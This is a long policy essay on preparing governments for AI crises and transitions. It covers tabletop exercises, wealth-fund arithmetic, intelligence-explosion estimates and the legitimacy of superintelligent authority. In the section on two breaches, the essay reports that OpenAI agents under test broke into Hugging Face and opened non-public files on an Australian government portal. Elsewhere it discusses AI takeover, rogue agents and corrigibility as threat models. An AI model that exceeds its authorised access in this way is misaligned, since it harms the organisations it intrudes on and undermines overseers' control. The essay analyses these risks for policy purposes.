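Players thought conventional diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough. They struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence, and an isolated cyber intrusion from one that was part of a wider attack, so they could not attribute the campaign or choose a response in time. State and local officials might face the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies or a good understanding of the systems involved.

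The players also concluded that the hostile messages worked because their audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. RAND therefore recommends treating public trust as a national security priority, and lists retraining workers as one way to support it. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) suggests that unions, employers and community organisations could provide credible information about AI, which may work better than official reassurance for people who distrust officials. But if the security framing led ministers to treat every complaint about lost jobs as foreign manipulation, people with real grievances would have another reason not to believe them.

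The largest set of games, ten exercises with 119 participants, concerned biology. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, and governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. This request is more familiar than one for a way to shut down robots, and public health agencies already know how to begin on it.

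*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a crisis game in which no attack occurs. China launches a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Players had to judge the technical claims of both.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company would mean admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. Officials could not test the model independently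 and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks.

They also spent time debating whether they were in a crisis at all. Escalation criteria agreed in advance could have prevented that debate. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model for anyone to download, so the government's influence over FlowGPT's developer no longer helped. International negotiations were too slow to be useful. The officials found that specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk was more useful than broad warnings or silence.

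### What such games cannot prove

Like sets of scenarios, the games do not measure how likely a crisis is. The designers also decide how capable the AI is, so a game in which nobody can stop a rogue agent is not evidence that a real rogue agent would be unstoppable.

Even a unanimous result would be weak evidence of what governments would do. If 65% of all possible groups would choose a certain response, all seven groups would still choose it about 5% of the time (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.049). The players were also not a random sample. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency games, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. One group of 12 had a single current or former government official, while another was made up entirely of officials.

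Players listing missing capabilities could ask for backup systems for finance, food and health care without giving anything up, a weakness that Davis's budget rule was meant to prevent. Their requests for coordination match the pilot ratings of state capabilities, but the raters were also working from imagined crises.

The early games also did not compare groups that had a capability with groups that lacked it. Smith and colleagues planned to let some future players attribute the attack quickly, to see whether this helped. They expected to need many more runs before judging which policies were best. Girven, who worked on several of the games, said that RAND would eventually combine the results from different scenarios.

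Real incidents are better evidence than rehearsals of how well a response works. *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations* (Jackson, Faith and Willis, 2010) took data on past performance from reports written after emergencies. Planners could use reports on cyberattacks and large power cuts in the same way, since these would involve many of the organisations that would respond to an AI emergency.

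A crisis game also needs an identifiable event to respond to. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux warns that people could lose their agency, the ability to set and pursue their own aims, without any "clear, dramatic moment". The change might just feel convenient. Officials could rehearse for such a gradual loss by playing the same game at several dates, such as years two, five and eight for the benefits system. In each session, the organisers would switch off the software and ask the remaining staff to decide a hundred cases by hand.

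### Two breaches and who found out first

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, they took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained the intrusion. OpenAI published its account in "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (August 2026). A month before the break-in, an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on an Australian government portal.

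| Event | Hugging Face | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | June |
| OpenAI learns that its agents were probably responsible | 20 July | August |
| Disclosure | Hugging Face announces the attack on 16 July | OpenAI tells the government on 10 September |

Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents had carried it out. A government that relied on developers to report incidents would have heard nothing from OpenAI until 20 July at the earliest. Organisations that suffer an attack therefore need somewhere to report it, even if they don't know AI was involved. The office that receives the reports must be able to ask every major developer to check its records the same day.

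In the Australian case, the government learned of the breach from OpenAI at least ten weeks after it happened. Asking victims to report would not have helped, because they cannot report what they haven't noticed. OpenAI took at least a month to notice the breach, then waited another 10 to 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. A rule requiring developers to notify within three days of discovery would have brought the news forward by one to five weeks, but it would not have made OpenAI notice sooner. Developers could delay their duty to report by not looking, so the rule should also require them to check regularly what their agents have done.

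*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency of incidents and then involve it in changing their security and safety procedures. But companies and officials first have to agree on what counts as an incident. A developer might consider it minor if a government file is opened without permission, while the government considers it serious. Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents*, recommend that companies and officials plan together what information they will need and how they will determine whether a significant incident has occurred.

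### Building the network before the crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that an AI crisis could lead to significant international reform if decision-makers are well prepared. Its case studies of past crises suggest that such reform works best when it draws on existing institutions, technical expertise and monitoring, and that countries do worse when they have to build these from scratch during an emergency. The disjointed international response to COVID-19 is one of its cautionary examples.

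Case studies cannot fully separate cause from effect, because governments may have built institutions in fields where they already agreed, and the agreement itself may have helped them when the crisis came. Still, the players' experience also supports preparing early. In all four Robot Insurgency games, they wanted a private channel to China about rogue AI, set up early enough for each side to get to know the other. The European officials also saw the attention and money that a crisis brings as a chance to pay for lasting preparations. A government could have a draft agreement and a costed list of reforms ready for that moment.

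### A checklist for judging an exercise

An exercise that goes smoothly was probably too easy. Anyone reviewing one can ask the organisers:

1. Did the people who would do the real jobs take part, along with their deputies and staff from the companies involved?
2. Did they have to act before they knew who or what was responsible?
3. Did they name the legal power behind each order, and did a lawyer check it?
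4. Did they have to manage without something the plan relies on, such as the developer's cooperation, the telephone network or their own AI tools?
5. Did anyone try the backup communications and shutdown procedures, or did they only discuss them?
6. Did they write the first public statement and agree on what to ask people to do?
7. Did the organisers measure the time from the first warning to the decision, and from the decision to the action?
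8. Did players who asked for new capabilities have to choose among them within a budget?
9. Does each lesson have a named person and a deadline, and have the organisers set a date to run the exercise again with the changes in place?

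## Deciding what must be settled before machines are ahead

A country that gets through an AI emergency will still have to decide how people will live if nobody needs their work, and whether the machines should have rights. It could put these questions off until it has superintelligent machines that do what people want, and then ask the machines for help. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that this would work for some problems and fail for others. They think AI will probably fit a century of technological progress into a decade, so some choices will be made before such machines can advise on them.

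### How a century could fit into a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort, which depends on the number of researchers and their productivity, grows by about 4% a year. They measure AI research effort as the amount of human research that would match what all the world's AI systems could contribute. On the trends of early 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability fell about tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models grew 2.5-fold. A year later, developers could therefore run 25 times as many copies of an equally good model (10 × 2.5), which is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate.

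Fast growth from a small base makes little difference at first. It starts to matter at parity, when AI contributes as much to research as people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and could come well within one. They describe two scenarios for the decade after it:

| Yearly growth after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training models | None | 2× |
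| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5× | 5× |
| Computing power for running models | 2× | 2.5× |
| AI research effort | 5× | 25× |
| AI research effort over the whole decade | About 10 million× | About 100 trillion× |

The aggressive scenario needs a feedback loop in which AI keeps improving the software it runs on. The estimated odds of such a loop are roughly even.

Ten times the research effort would not produce ten times the progress, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work and the easiest discoveries come first. To allow for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard model from growth economics:

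growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. With effort growing at 4% a year, technology settles at a growth rate of 1.25% (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4). Making it grow ten times as fast for a decade takes two increases:

1. Effort has to jump about 21.5-fold at the start, because of duplication (10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5).
2. It then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because discoveries get harder. Over ten years that is about 29-fold (1.4¹⁰).

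Multiplied together, these come to roughly 620. The conservative scenario has a ten-million-fold increase, enough for more than 300 years of progress in the decade.

The weakest step is the assumption that thinking can substitute for the rest of research. More thinking does not make a drug trial run faster, and a laboratory with a million brilliant advisers still has a limited number of machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and other fields with few experiments could raise the average rate of progress by themselves, and that abundant thinking would make each experiment more useful. They also increase the effort required by a further factor of ten, and the conservative scenario still easily exceeds it.

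But MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that another model makes the case much less clear. If the tasks that researchers can do in parallel gradually run out, growth might depend on the logarithm of effort. Ten million times the effort would then raise technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, or 13 times the usual rate, but growth would reach that rate only at the end of the decade. If effort climbed steadily to that level, growth would average about seven times the usual rate over the decade, before allowing for discoveries getting harder.

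A planner should therefore treat "a century in a decade" as one estimate among several. Even thirty years of progress in ten would strain governments, because people don't think or negotiate faster when technology advances faster. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if he and his colleagues had had only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

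### Which problems can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for the decisions that people would have to make in such a decade. Their list covers AI takeover, new weapons, seizures of power by a small group, technology that lets rulers fix their values permanently, the treatment of digital minds, the ownership of space, competition that rewards recklessness, and damage to public reasoning. They add the chance of great abundance, which people could waste, and challenges that nobody has yet imagined.

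To decide whether a challenge can wait for aligned superintelligence, meaning superintelligence that reliably does what people intend, a planner can ask three questions:

1. Will the problem arrive before AI that can solve it?
2. Will a chance to deal with it disappear before then?
3. Could work done now make the help arrive sooner, make it better, or give more people access to it?

If the answer to all three questions is no, the problem can wait. A laboratory that expects AI to transform drug discovery soon gains little by hiring more people to search for drugs by hand. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later. For an attempt to seize power, the answer to the first question is yes, because someone could use moderately capable AI to take over a government and would then control the superintelligence that was supposed to help.

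Chances to settle these questions disappear for several reasons. Early rules set precedents, and the last major treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Treaties, elections and training also take years, and clever machines may not shorten them much. The least familiar reason is that a deal to share the gains is easier to reach while nobody knows who will come out ahead. The US and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the wealth from superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of it. The average share is the same, but the guarantee removes the risk of ending up with nothing. Once one country has won, it has no reason to make that deal. The argument assumes that leaders mainly want wealth and value the first trillion dollars more than the tenth. A leader who wants to dominate a rival might prefer to gamble.

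The three questions leave out two difficulties. A government has to know that its superintelligence is aligned before relying on it, and Christiano and others doubt that anyone can yet check this. A machine may also give excellent advice about a choice without being entitled to make the choice. For income, political leverage, legal standing and self-understanding, the useful question is which parts of each issue a government can postpone.

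### Income

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents the company's ideas for sharing the gains from superintelligence. OpenAI calls them "early and exploratory", and had received more than 400 responses by June. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* summarises the proposals on income:

- A public wealth fund would invest in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens.
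- Governments would raise capital gains taxes on the rich, and tax lasting profits from AI and perhaps automated labour.
- Employers and unions would try out a 32-hour week at full pay, and keep it if output held up.
- Cash, training and unemployment support would expand automatically when disruption passed a set threshold, and shrink again afterwards.

The 32-hour week is the easiest to postpone, since employers can test it at any time. To keep output the same after a cut from 40 hours, staff must produce 25% more per hour. An employer whose staff can do that could instead keep the 40-hour week and dismiss a fifth of them. A 32-hour week therefore shares out the remaining work, but it does not help people whose employers no longer need them at all.

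The fund could support those people if it were big enough. To pay every American adult $10,000 a year from a 4% return after inflation, it would need $250,000 per adult ($10,000 ÷ 0.04), or $67.5 trillion for about 270 million adults. For comparison, *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) links to an estimate that American workers earn about $18 trillion a year in total. That estimate may be too high, because it comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work and uses the figure to show how large its market could be.

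| Yearly payment per adult | Assets per adult | Size of fund | Payments as a share of current pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $25,000 | $6.75 trillion | 1.5% |
| $10,000 | $250,000 | $67.5 trillion | 15% |
| $66,700 | $1.67 million | $450 trillion | 100% |

A fund worth almost four years of everybody's pay would thus replace only 15% of that pay each year. The fund would have to be $90 trillion at a 3% return, or $54 trillion at 5%.

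OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out where the money would come from. In *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels recalls a separate suggestion by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that companies above a certain size give the fund 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. If the fund kept all its shares and the levy diluted every owner equally, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years (1 − 0.975¹⁰). For those stakes to be worth $67.5 trillion by then, the companies' combined value would have to be about $300 trillion.

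Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes a later, more modest proposal, discussed in very preliminary talks in July, to give the US government a stake in OpenAI, with other AI companies to follow. A blog post about the talks, *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, puts the stake at 5% and argues that it is too small to cover the damage if AI is as disruptive as its makers claim. The arithmetic supports that objection. A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion is $50 billion, or $185 per adult, which would pay about $7.40 a year at a 4% return.

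These calculations look hopeless because they assume today's economy. If a technology explosion made the country several times richer, a payment of $10,000 might be easy to afford. A government can therefore postpone deciding how much to pay, but it should settle who has a claim on the profits while nobody knows which companies will make them. An owner who doubts that his company will ever earn trillions gives up little by agreeing to share profits above that level. Once the profits arrive, he has much more to lose and can pay for a long fight against sharing them.

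The claim must also be hard to cancel. OpenAI's original structure would have shared its profits above a certain level with the world if AGI came to dominate the economy. By April 2025, according to Drago and Laine, the company was changing that structure to remove the limits on what it could keep. Shares that people already hold, or a claim written into law, would be harder to withdraw than a company's promise.

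OpenAI has an obvious stake in this debate, and it admits in its own paper that the gains may end up with a few firms like itself. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a ‘New Deal’*, collected reactions to the paper. The economist Lucia Velasco called OpenAI the most interested party in the debate, but thought the paper should be taken seriously as a way of setting the agenda. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought the ideas so politically difficult that, without a real push behind them, they amounted to cover for "regulatory nihilism". Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI liked some of the suggestions but pointed to the company's lobbying. OpenAI's president is the biggest donor to a political group that has opposed the author of New York's AI safety law. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence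 Age’ is a Policymercial*, adds that the paper appeared as the company faced growing competition and prepared to sell shares to the public.

This is a reason for someone other than OpenAI to design the wealth fund, though not a reason to reject the idea. Ownership also creates a conflict of interest for the state. As Axios notes, a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to restrict a model. If a risky release added $100 billion to the company's value, a 5% stake would gain $5 billion. Spreading the fund across the whole economy would weaken the incentive to allow such a release, because an accident that hurt other businesses would hurt the fund too.

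### Political leverage

A wealth fund gives people an income but no power to stop a later government from taking it away. In a 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose that power. As MacAskill and Moorhouse summarise it, AI would make economies, governments and cultures less and less dependent on human participation. People would choose to hand over influence step by step, because the machines did each job better. Competition would push them to continue even if they disliked the result, since a firm or country that kept people in charge would fall behind.

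Drago and Laine explain why a state might then stop looking after its citizens. They call their mechanism the intelligence curse:

1. Firms stop hiring beginners, then replace more senior staff as AI improves. In their example, a system does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs.
2. As wages disappear, governments collect less tax from workers and more from AI companies and the firms that use AI.
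3. Schools, roads and fair courts no longer bring in much revenue, because most of them paid off by making people more productive.
4. Governments spend on power stations and data centres instead. People without an income then have little to bargain with.

Suppose a school place costs $100,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime taxes by $150,000. Even a selfish government would pay for it. If automation cuts the extra tax to $20,000, the government loses $80,000 on each place and will keep paying only if it cares about the pupil or fears the parents. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how the curse removes the financial reason for serving citizens and leaves other reasons in place.

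Drago and Laine base their prediction on rentier states, countries that live off oil and minerals. Economists have found that such countries often grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Malik (2017), in *Rethinking the Rentier Curse*, argues that foreign aid, remittances and government manipulation of the economy can hold back development as oil does. If so, the problem comes less from oil than from income that doesn't depend on a productive population, which makes the comparison with AI more plausible.

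But rentier states vary widely. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each had the same autocrat from then on. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on welfare according to how threatened they feel, so a ruler may look after people he doesn't need if he fears them.

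This makes the prediction less certain, though not necessarily less worrying. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, to put down a revolt. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a dictator with loyal machines would no longer face the risk of refusal. Citizens could then lose the ability to threaten a government at about the same time as they stopped being useful to it.

Norway is a stronger objection. It gets about 30% of state revenue from oil and looks after its people very well. It was a democracy long before it found the oil, so its voters could decide how to use the money. Pensioners also count against the theory, since rich democracies spend heavily on them. A defender could answer that pensioners have children who work, and that workers expect to grow old. Nobody knows whether a democracy would treat its citizens as well if almost none of them worked.

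Other critics expect people to keep certain jobs because customers prefer a human. Drago and Laine reply that parents, for example, may well want a human teacher but can't pay one without an income, and the state may see no return on funding a school. This reply assumes that voters have already failed to protect school budgets. Drago and Laine also accept that regulation, unions and cautious managers could slow automation, and they cite one economic scenario in which wages fall sharply but later recover.

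The analogy also reveals a problem with OpenAI's tax proposals. In 2022, the average OECD government got 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes. Drago and Laine would take a much higher share as a sign that the curse had begun. But a government that followed OpenAI's advice and moved taxes from wages to AI profits would raise that share itself and depend more on the companies it is supposed to regulate. Giving people their own investment accounts, which Axios says Anthropic has supported, would partly avoid this because the state would again get some of its revenue by taxing citizens. However, the state could still confiscate the accounts.

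Political leverage is the clearest example of something that cannot wait, because people can use it only while they have it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI researchers form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross agreed lines. The researchers would lose most of this leverage once machines did the research. The 1,300 AI company employees who wrote to the US government in July 2026 were using the same temporary leverage. Other voters and workers will keep theirs for longer, but they too would do better to win constitutional protections before they need them.

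### The legal standing of AI systems

AI systems currently have no legal rights. MacAskill and Moorhouse separate two issues that governments will face. The practical one concerns AI agents, which act on someone's behalf. Courts need to know who pays when an agent causes harm, how to trace its actions to a user, and what happens when it crosses a border. The harder issue is whether some systems will be conscious and have interests of their own.

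Scientists don't agree on what makes anything conscious, so companies may build vast numbers of conscious digital minds without knowing it. Familiar ideas about death and voting also fit these minds badly. A person dies once, but a digital mind can come back from a saved copy or run as thousands of copies at the same time. If each copy had a vote, a system that made 300 million copies of itself could outvote the US electorate.

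MacAskill and Moorhouse see a case for letting digital minds own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. These rights could prevent terrible mistreatment, and they might also make everyone safer, because a system that can pursue its aims legally has less reason to deceive people or seize power. But a machine with property and income would have more power if it turned against people, and machines that outcompete humans in the market could speed up gradual disempowerment. Protections for AI welfare might also rule out some methods researchers use to control AI systems.

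Asking a superintelligent machine whether it is conscious would not reliably settle the question, because the companies that train these systems also influence the answer. A firm selling AI companions benefits if they seem to have feelings, while a firm selling AI workers benefits if they deny having any and say they enjoy serving. Either could train its products accordingly. A machine's testimony is therefore poor evidence unless researchers can check it in some other way. They need to develop ways to do so before the industry depends on the answer.

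Deciding early also risks setting a bad precedent. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that early decisions about technical standards and websites' liability for what users post still shape the internet. Rights are also hard to withdraw. If an AI system had owned a company for ten years and a court then cancelled its right to do so, the company's customers, lenders and employees would all lose out.

A legislature could begin with the decisions that are easiest to reverse. It could make a person or company liable for every AI agent, which would settle who pays for harm without deciding whether the agent has interests. It could require developers to keep a saved copy of any advanced system they retire, so that a later generation could still treat it differently. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest minimum standards for any mind that might be sentient, including the ability to state its interests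 accurately and to refuse a task for good reason. The legislature could postpone decisions on property and voting rights, provided the law set a date for reviewing them. Delay carries a moral risk, because if these systems do suffer, they would go on suffering in the meantime.

### Living without intellectual primacy

Existing plans contain very little about how people will see themselves when machines think better than they do. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* has headings for electricity grids, portable benefits and incident reports, but none for this. Its closest proposal is to expand jobs in care, education and community services. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to make discoveries as unsettling as evolution was, and worry that people will ignore them. They don't consider what it would be like to learn such things from a machine because no human could have discovered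 them. Those who favour succession do address the subject, but by giving up on human primacy.

OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* comes closer. The foundation wants to understand when work provides "meaning, purpose, and satisfaction", and how more people could have such work. This is a sensible question, but it covers only part of the loss. A nurse might keep a satisfying job and still find it humbling that a machine makes every diagnosis, while someone who hates their job might be perfectly happy after losing it.

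People have kept playing chess since machines surpassed them, but this is only partly reassuring, because they do so in a world where almost everything else still depends on people.

A government can reasonably leave most of this to families, religions, artists and friends, who are better at it than ministries. Aligned machines might help too, perhaps as patient companions or good teachers. Some of it must be done before machines are ahead, though. Researchers who want to know how the change affects people need to record first how people feel about their abilities and their work, because nobody can collect that evidence later. They could start with translators and programmers, who already work alongside capable machines.

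Schools also change slowly. A child who starts at five in 2026 will leave at 18 in 2039. If teachers spend those years telling her that the reason to learn is to be useful to an employer, she may leave believing she had no reason to learn. They could also give her other reasons, such as understanding the world, judging a machine's answers and taking part in public life. Russell worries that AI will remove much of the incentive to learn, and a population that stopped learning would also find it harder to keep its machines under control.

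### If the fast decade never comes

Many experts doubt that any of this is close. The median forecast for AGI from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is 2050, and O'Shaughnessy points out that many promising trends in machine learning came to nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they can't be sure of an intelligence explosion this century, and that AI might be only as important as personal computers or the internet.

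Their case depends less on when AI matches human researchers than on how fast progress is afterwards. Their decade begins at that point, so if it comes in 2050 instead of 2030, governments have twenty more years to prepare for the same problem. But if the need for experiments and factories keeps progress at its usual pace, governments can mostly deal with AI as they have dealt with other technologies, by trying things and correcting their mistakes.

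MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much of the preparation is cheap, and that nobody can buy home insurance once smoke is coming under the kitchen door. This is a good argument for cheap measures only, so a planner has to look at what each would cost if the fast decade never came:

| Measure | If AI progress turns out to be slow | Do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit systems that can pay everyone quickly | Useful in any recession or pandemic | Yes |
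| A legal claim on extreme AI profits | Costs little, because such profits never appear | Yes |
| A $67.5 trillion fund | Needs enormous taxes on an ordinary economy | No |
| Trials of a 32-hour week | Show whether output holds up | Yes |
| A compulsory 32-hour week at full pay | Could cut output by up to a fifth | No |
| Clear liability for AI agents | Useful for the agents people already have | Yes |
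| Property rights for AI systems | Create claims that are hard to cancel | No |
| Broader aims in schools | Still a good education | Yes |

Benefit systems deserve more attention than they get, because they take years to build and every plan for income relies on them. For example, even a country with a rich fund needs its citizens' bank details to pay them a dividend.

The measures marked "no" could still become necessary, so a government should decide what would lead it to adopt them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreed sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. That would be a poor trigger for income support, because many office workers could lose their jobs without an explosion or still have them when one begins. Wages as a share of national income would be a better indicator. The law that set up the fund could raise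 the companies' contributions whenever that share stayed below an agreed level for a year.

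## Setting limits on authority held by more capable machines

A law that raises companies' contributions to a wealth fund when wages fall still leaves people in charge. But if an AI system forecasts wages better than the finance ministry for ten years, ministers may want to let it set the contributions, and later the taxes. Political philosophers have written a great deal about when people should obey a king, a court or a central bank. These are all made up of people, so the theories may not fit a ruler that thinks far better than anyone it governs.

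### Which way the transition pushes policy

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, look for guidance that people with different values could all use. They start with whatever policy a person prefers today and ask in which direction the special features of a transition to superintelligence should move that preference. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point.

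Suppose someone gives economic equality an emphasis *X* today. A function *f* converts *X* into the emphasis she should give it under the special circumstances *Y* of the transition. A socialist and a libertarian start from different values of *X*, and *f* may move both towards more redistribution without bringing them into agreement. The method works only if *f* follows a pattern across ideologies, rather than needing a separate answer for each one.

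The results fall into four groups of desiderata, or desirable features of policy:

- Efficiency means protecting and enlarging the total that people have to share. If superintelligence led to a cheap doomsday device, stopping its use might take intensive global surveillance. Governments should therefore care more than they do today about being able to take drastic action in time.
- Allocation is about who gets what. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI bears her share of the risk, so fairness gives her a claim on the benefits. Generosity could also become cheap. If the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold from its 2017 size, about six doublings, 5% of output would pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year.
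- Population concerns the creation of digital minds. Many states support children whose parents cannot, and that promise would bankrupt them if a digital parent could copy itself a million times.
- Process is about how people make decisions. Consent makes many deals acceptable, but it would mean little if a "super-persuader" could talk almost anyone into almost anything.

The policy directions that Bostrom and colleagues propose don't specify how far to go, and some of them conflict. They want governments to be able to decide quickly and impose the decision worldwide, which favours a strong central authority, perhaps one that relies on machines. They also worry that the transition could undermine consent and accountability, which favours tighter limits on any such authority. Their work helps planners understand why handing power to machines will be tempting, but planners need another basis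 for setting the limits.

### The assumption behind theories of government

In *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (April 2026), Rost, who heads an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, proposes a way to assess such limits. He argues that theories of government depend on the unstated assumption that rulers and ruled think in broadly the same way and can roughly understand each other, which he calls *cognitive comparability*. He draws on several political philosophers, and the assumption matters more to some of their arguments than to others.

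John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Officials must therefore give "public reasons", which citizens can assess for themselves. If a machine banned a chemical for reasons that no chemist could understand, nobody could tell whether they were acceptable.

Joseph Raz is more accommodating. He treats authority as a service that is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. A walker who wants to get down a mountain alive can follow a guide without knowing how the guide reads the snow, as long as she can check from the guide's record that clients usually get home.

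David Estlund argues that knowing better than other people doesn't give someone authority over them, and he calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know that her neighbour should stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle her to confiscate his cigarettes. The argument hardly depends on the two having similar cognitive abilities. A machine's right to command would still need a separate justification, however good its judgement became.

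Robert Dahl attacked "guardianship", the idea that a class of wise people should rule, because he thought no human group could have the knowledge and virtue the job demands. A superintelligent machine might have the knowledge, which would remove part of his objection. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* argues that the most popular objections to rule by the most competent do not apply to AI. Its own objection is that a people ruled in this way gets too little chance to build up a record of moral achievement. Voters who abolish the death penalty after decades of argument share an achievement that they would lack if a machine had abolished it for them. Bostrom and colleagues are less sure that participation would keep its value. They suggest that people might come to find it "quaint and perverse" to take part in politics if they only made the results worse.

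Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, whether or not that power is used. In his example, a horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes is not free, because the rider can pull the reins at any moment. By this standard, even a perfectly kind superintelligence would dominate people if they could not control what it did.

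Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, doubts that domination by a more capable machine must be bad. If domination were always bad, people should not want a perfectly good and all-powerful God to exist, a conclusion many would reject. Luck also imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that decides to wipe out every other civilisation in the galaxy. A machine able to stop this would dominate humanity, but that future seems better than one in which nothing could stop it. Luck concludes that people should want the best amount of freedom, which may be less than the maximum, as it is for children, whose parents dominate them.

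But other adults can take a child away from a cruel parent, and nobody could rescue humanity from a cruel superintelligence. Luck is also not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler. The argument therefore shows that domination might be tolerable, but gives a government no way to find out whether it would be.

### Six tests

Rost draws six dimensions from these arguments and others from law and AI safety. He applies them first to human institutions and then to an imagined machine that is far more capable than any person or institution. The machine has constitutional authority over one area, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human governments keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the machine's role, and must periodically renew it. Rost assumes that the machine at least tries to do its job.

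| Dimension | Question | Human example | Verdict on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | What gives it the right to decide? | Sentencing software in Wisconsin | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Does anyone have to justify its decisions and face consequences? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress, though this is contested |
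| Non-domination | Can people contest and direct what it does? | European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels cannot? | EU "yellow card" | Fails, but design might repair it |
| Institutional resilience | Does everything else keep working if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but design might repair it |

None of the human examples transfers easily to machines. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, although its developer kept the method secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and barred judges from letting it determine a sentence. Researchers later found that COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers did.

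Roman dictators held full power for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, won his war and resigned after sixteen days, but the people around him expected him to resign and could have punished him if he hadn't. In the twentieth century, emergency powers often outlasted the emergency. The EU's yellow card procedure lets national parliaments demand a review of a proposed law if parliaments with a third of the votes object within eight weeks. It was first used in 2012, by twelve parliaments. The Commission withdrew the proposal, though it could legally have gone ahead, and said the reason was a lack of support among governments.

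Rost considers a proposal inadequate if it fails on any one of six dimensions, but concedes that no existing body satisfies all six perfectly. The European Commission would probably fail by that standard. Planners will learn more by using the framework to compare the machine with the institution it would replace.

### What design can repair

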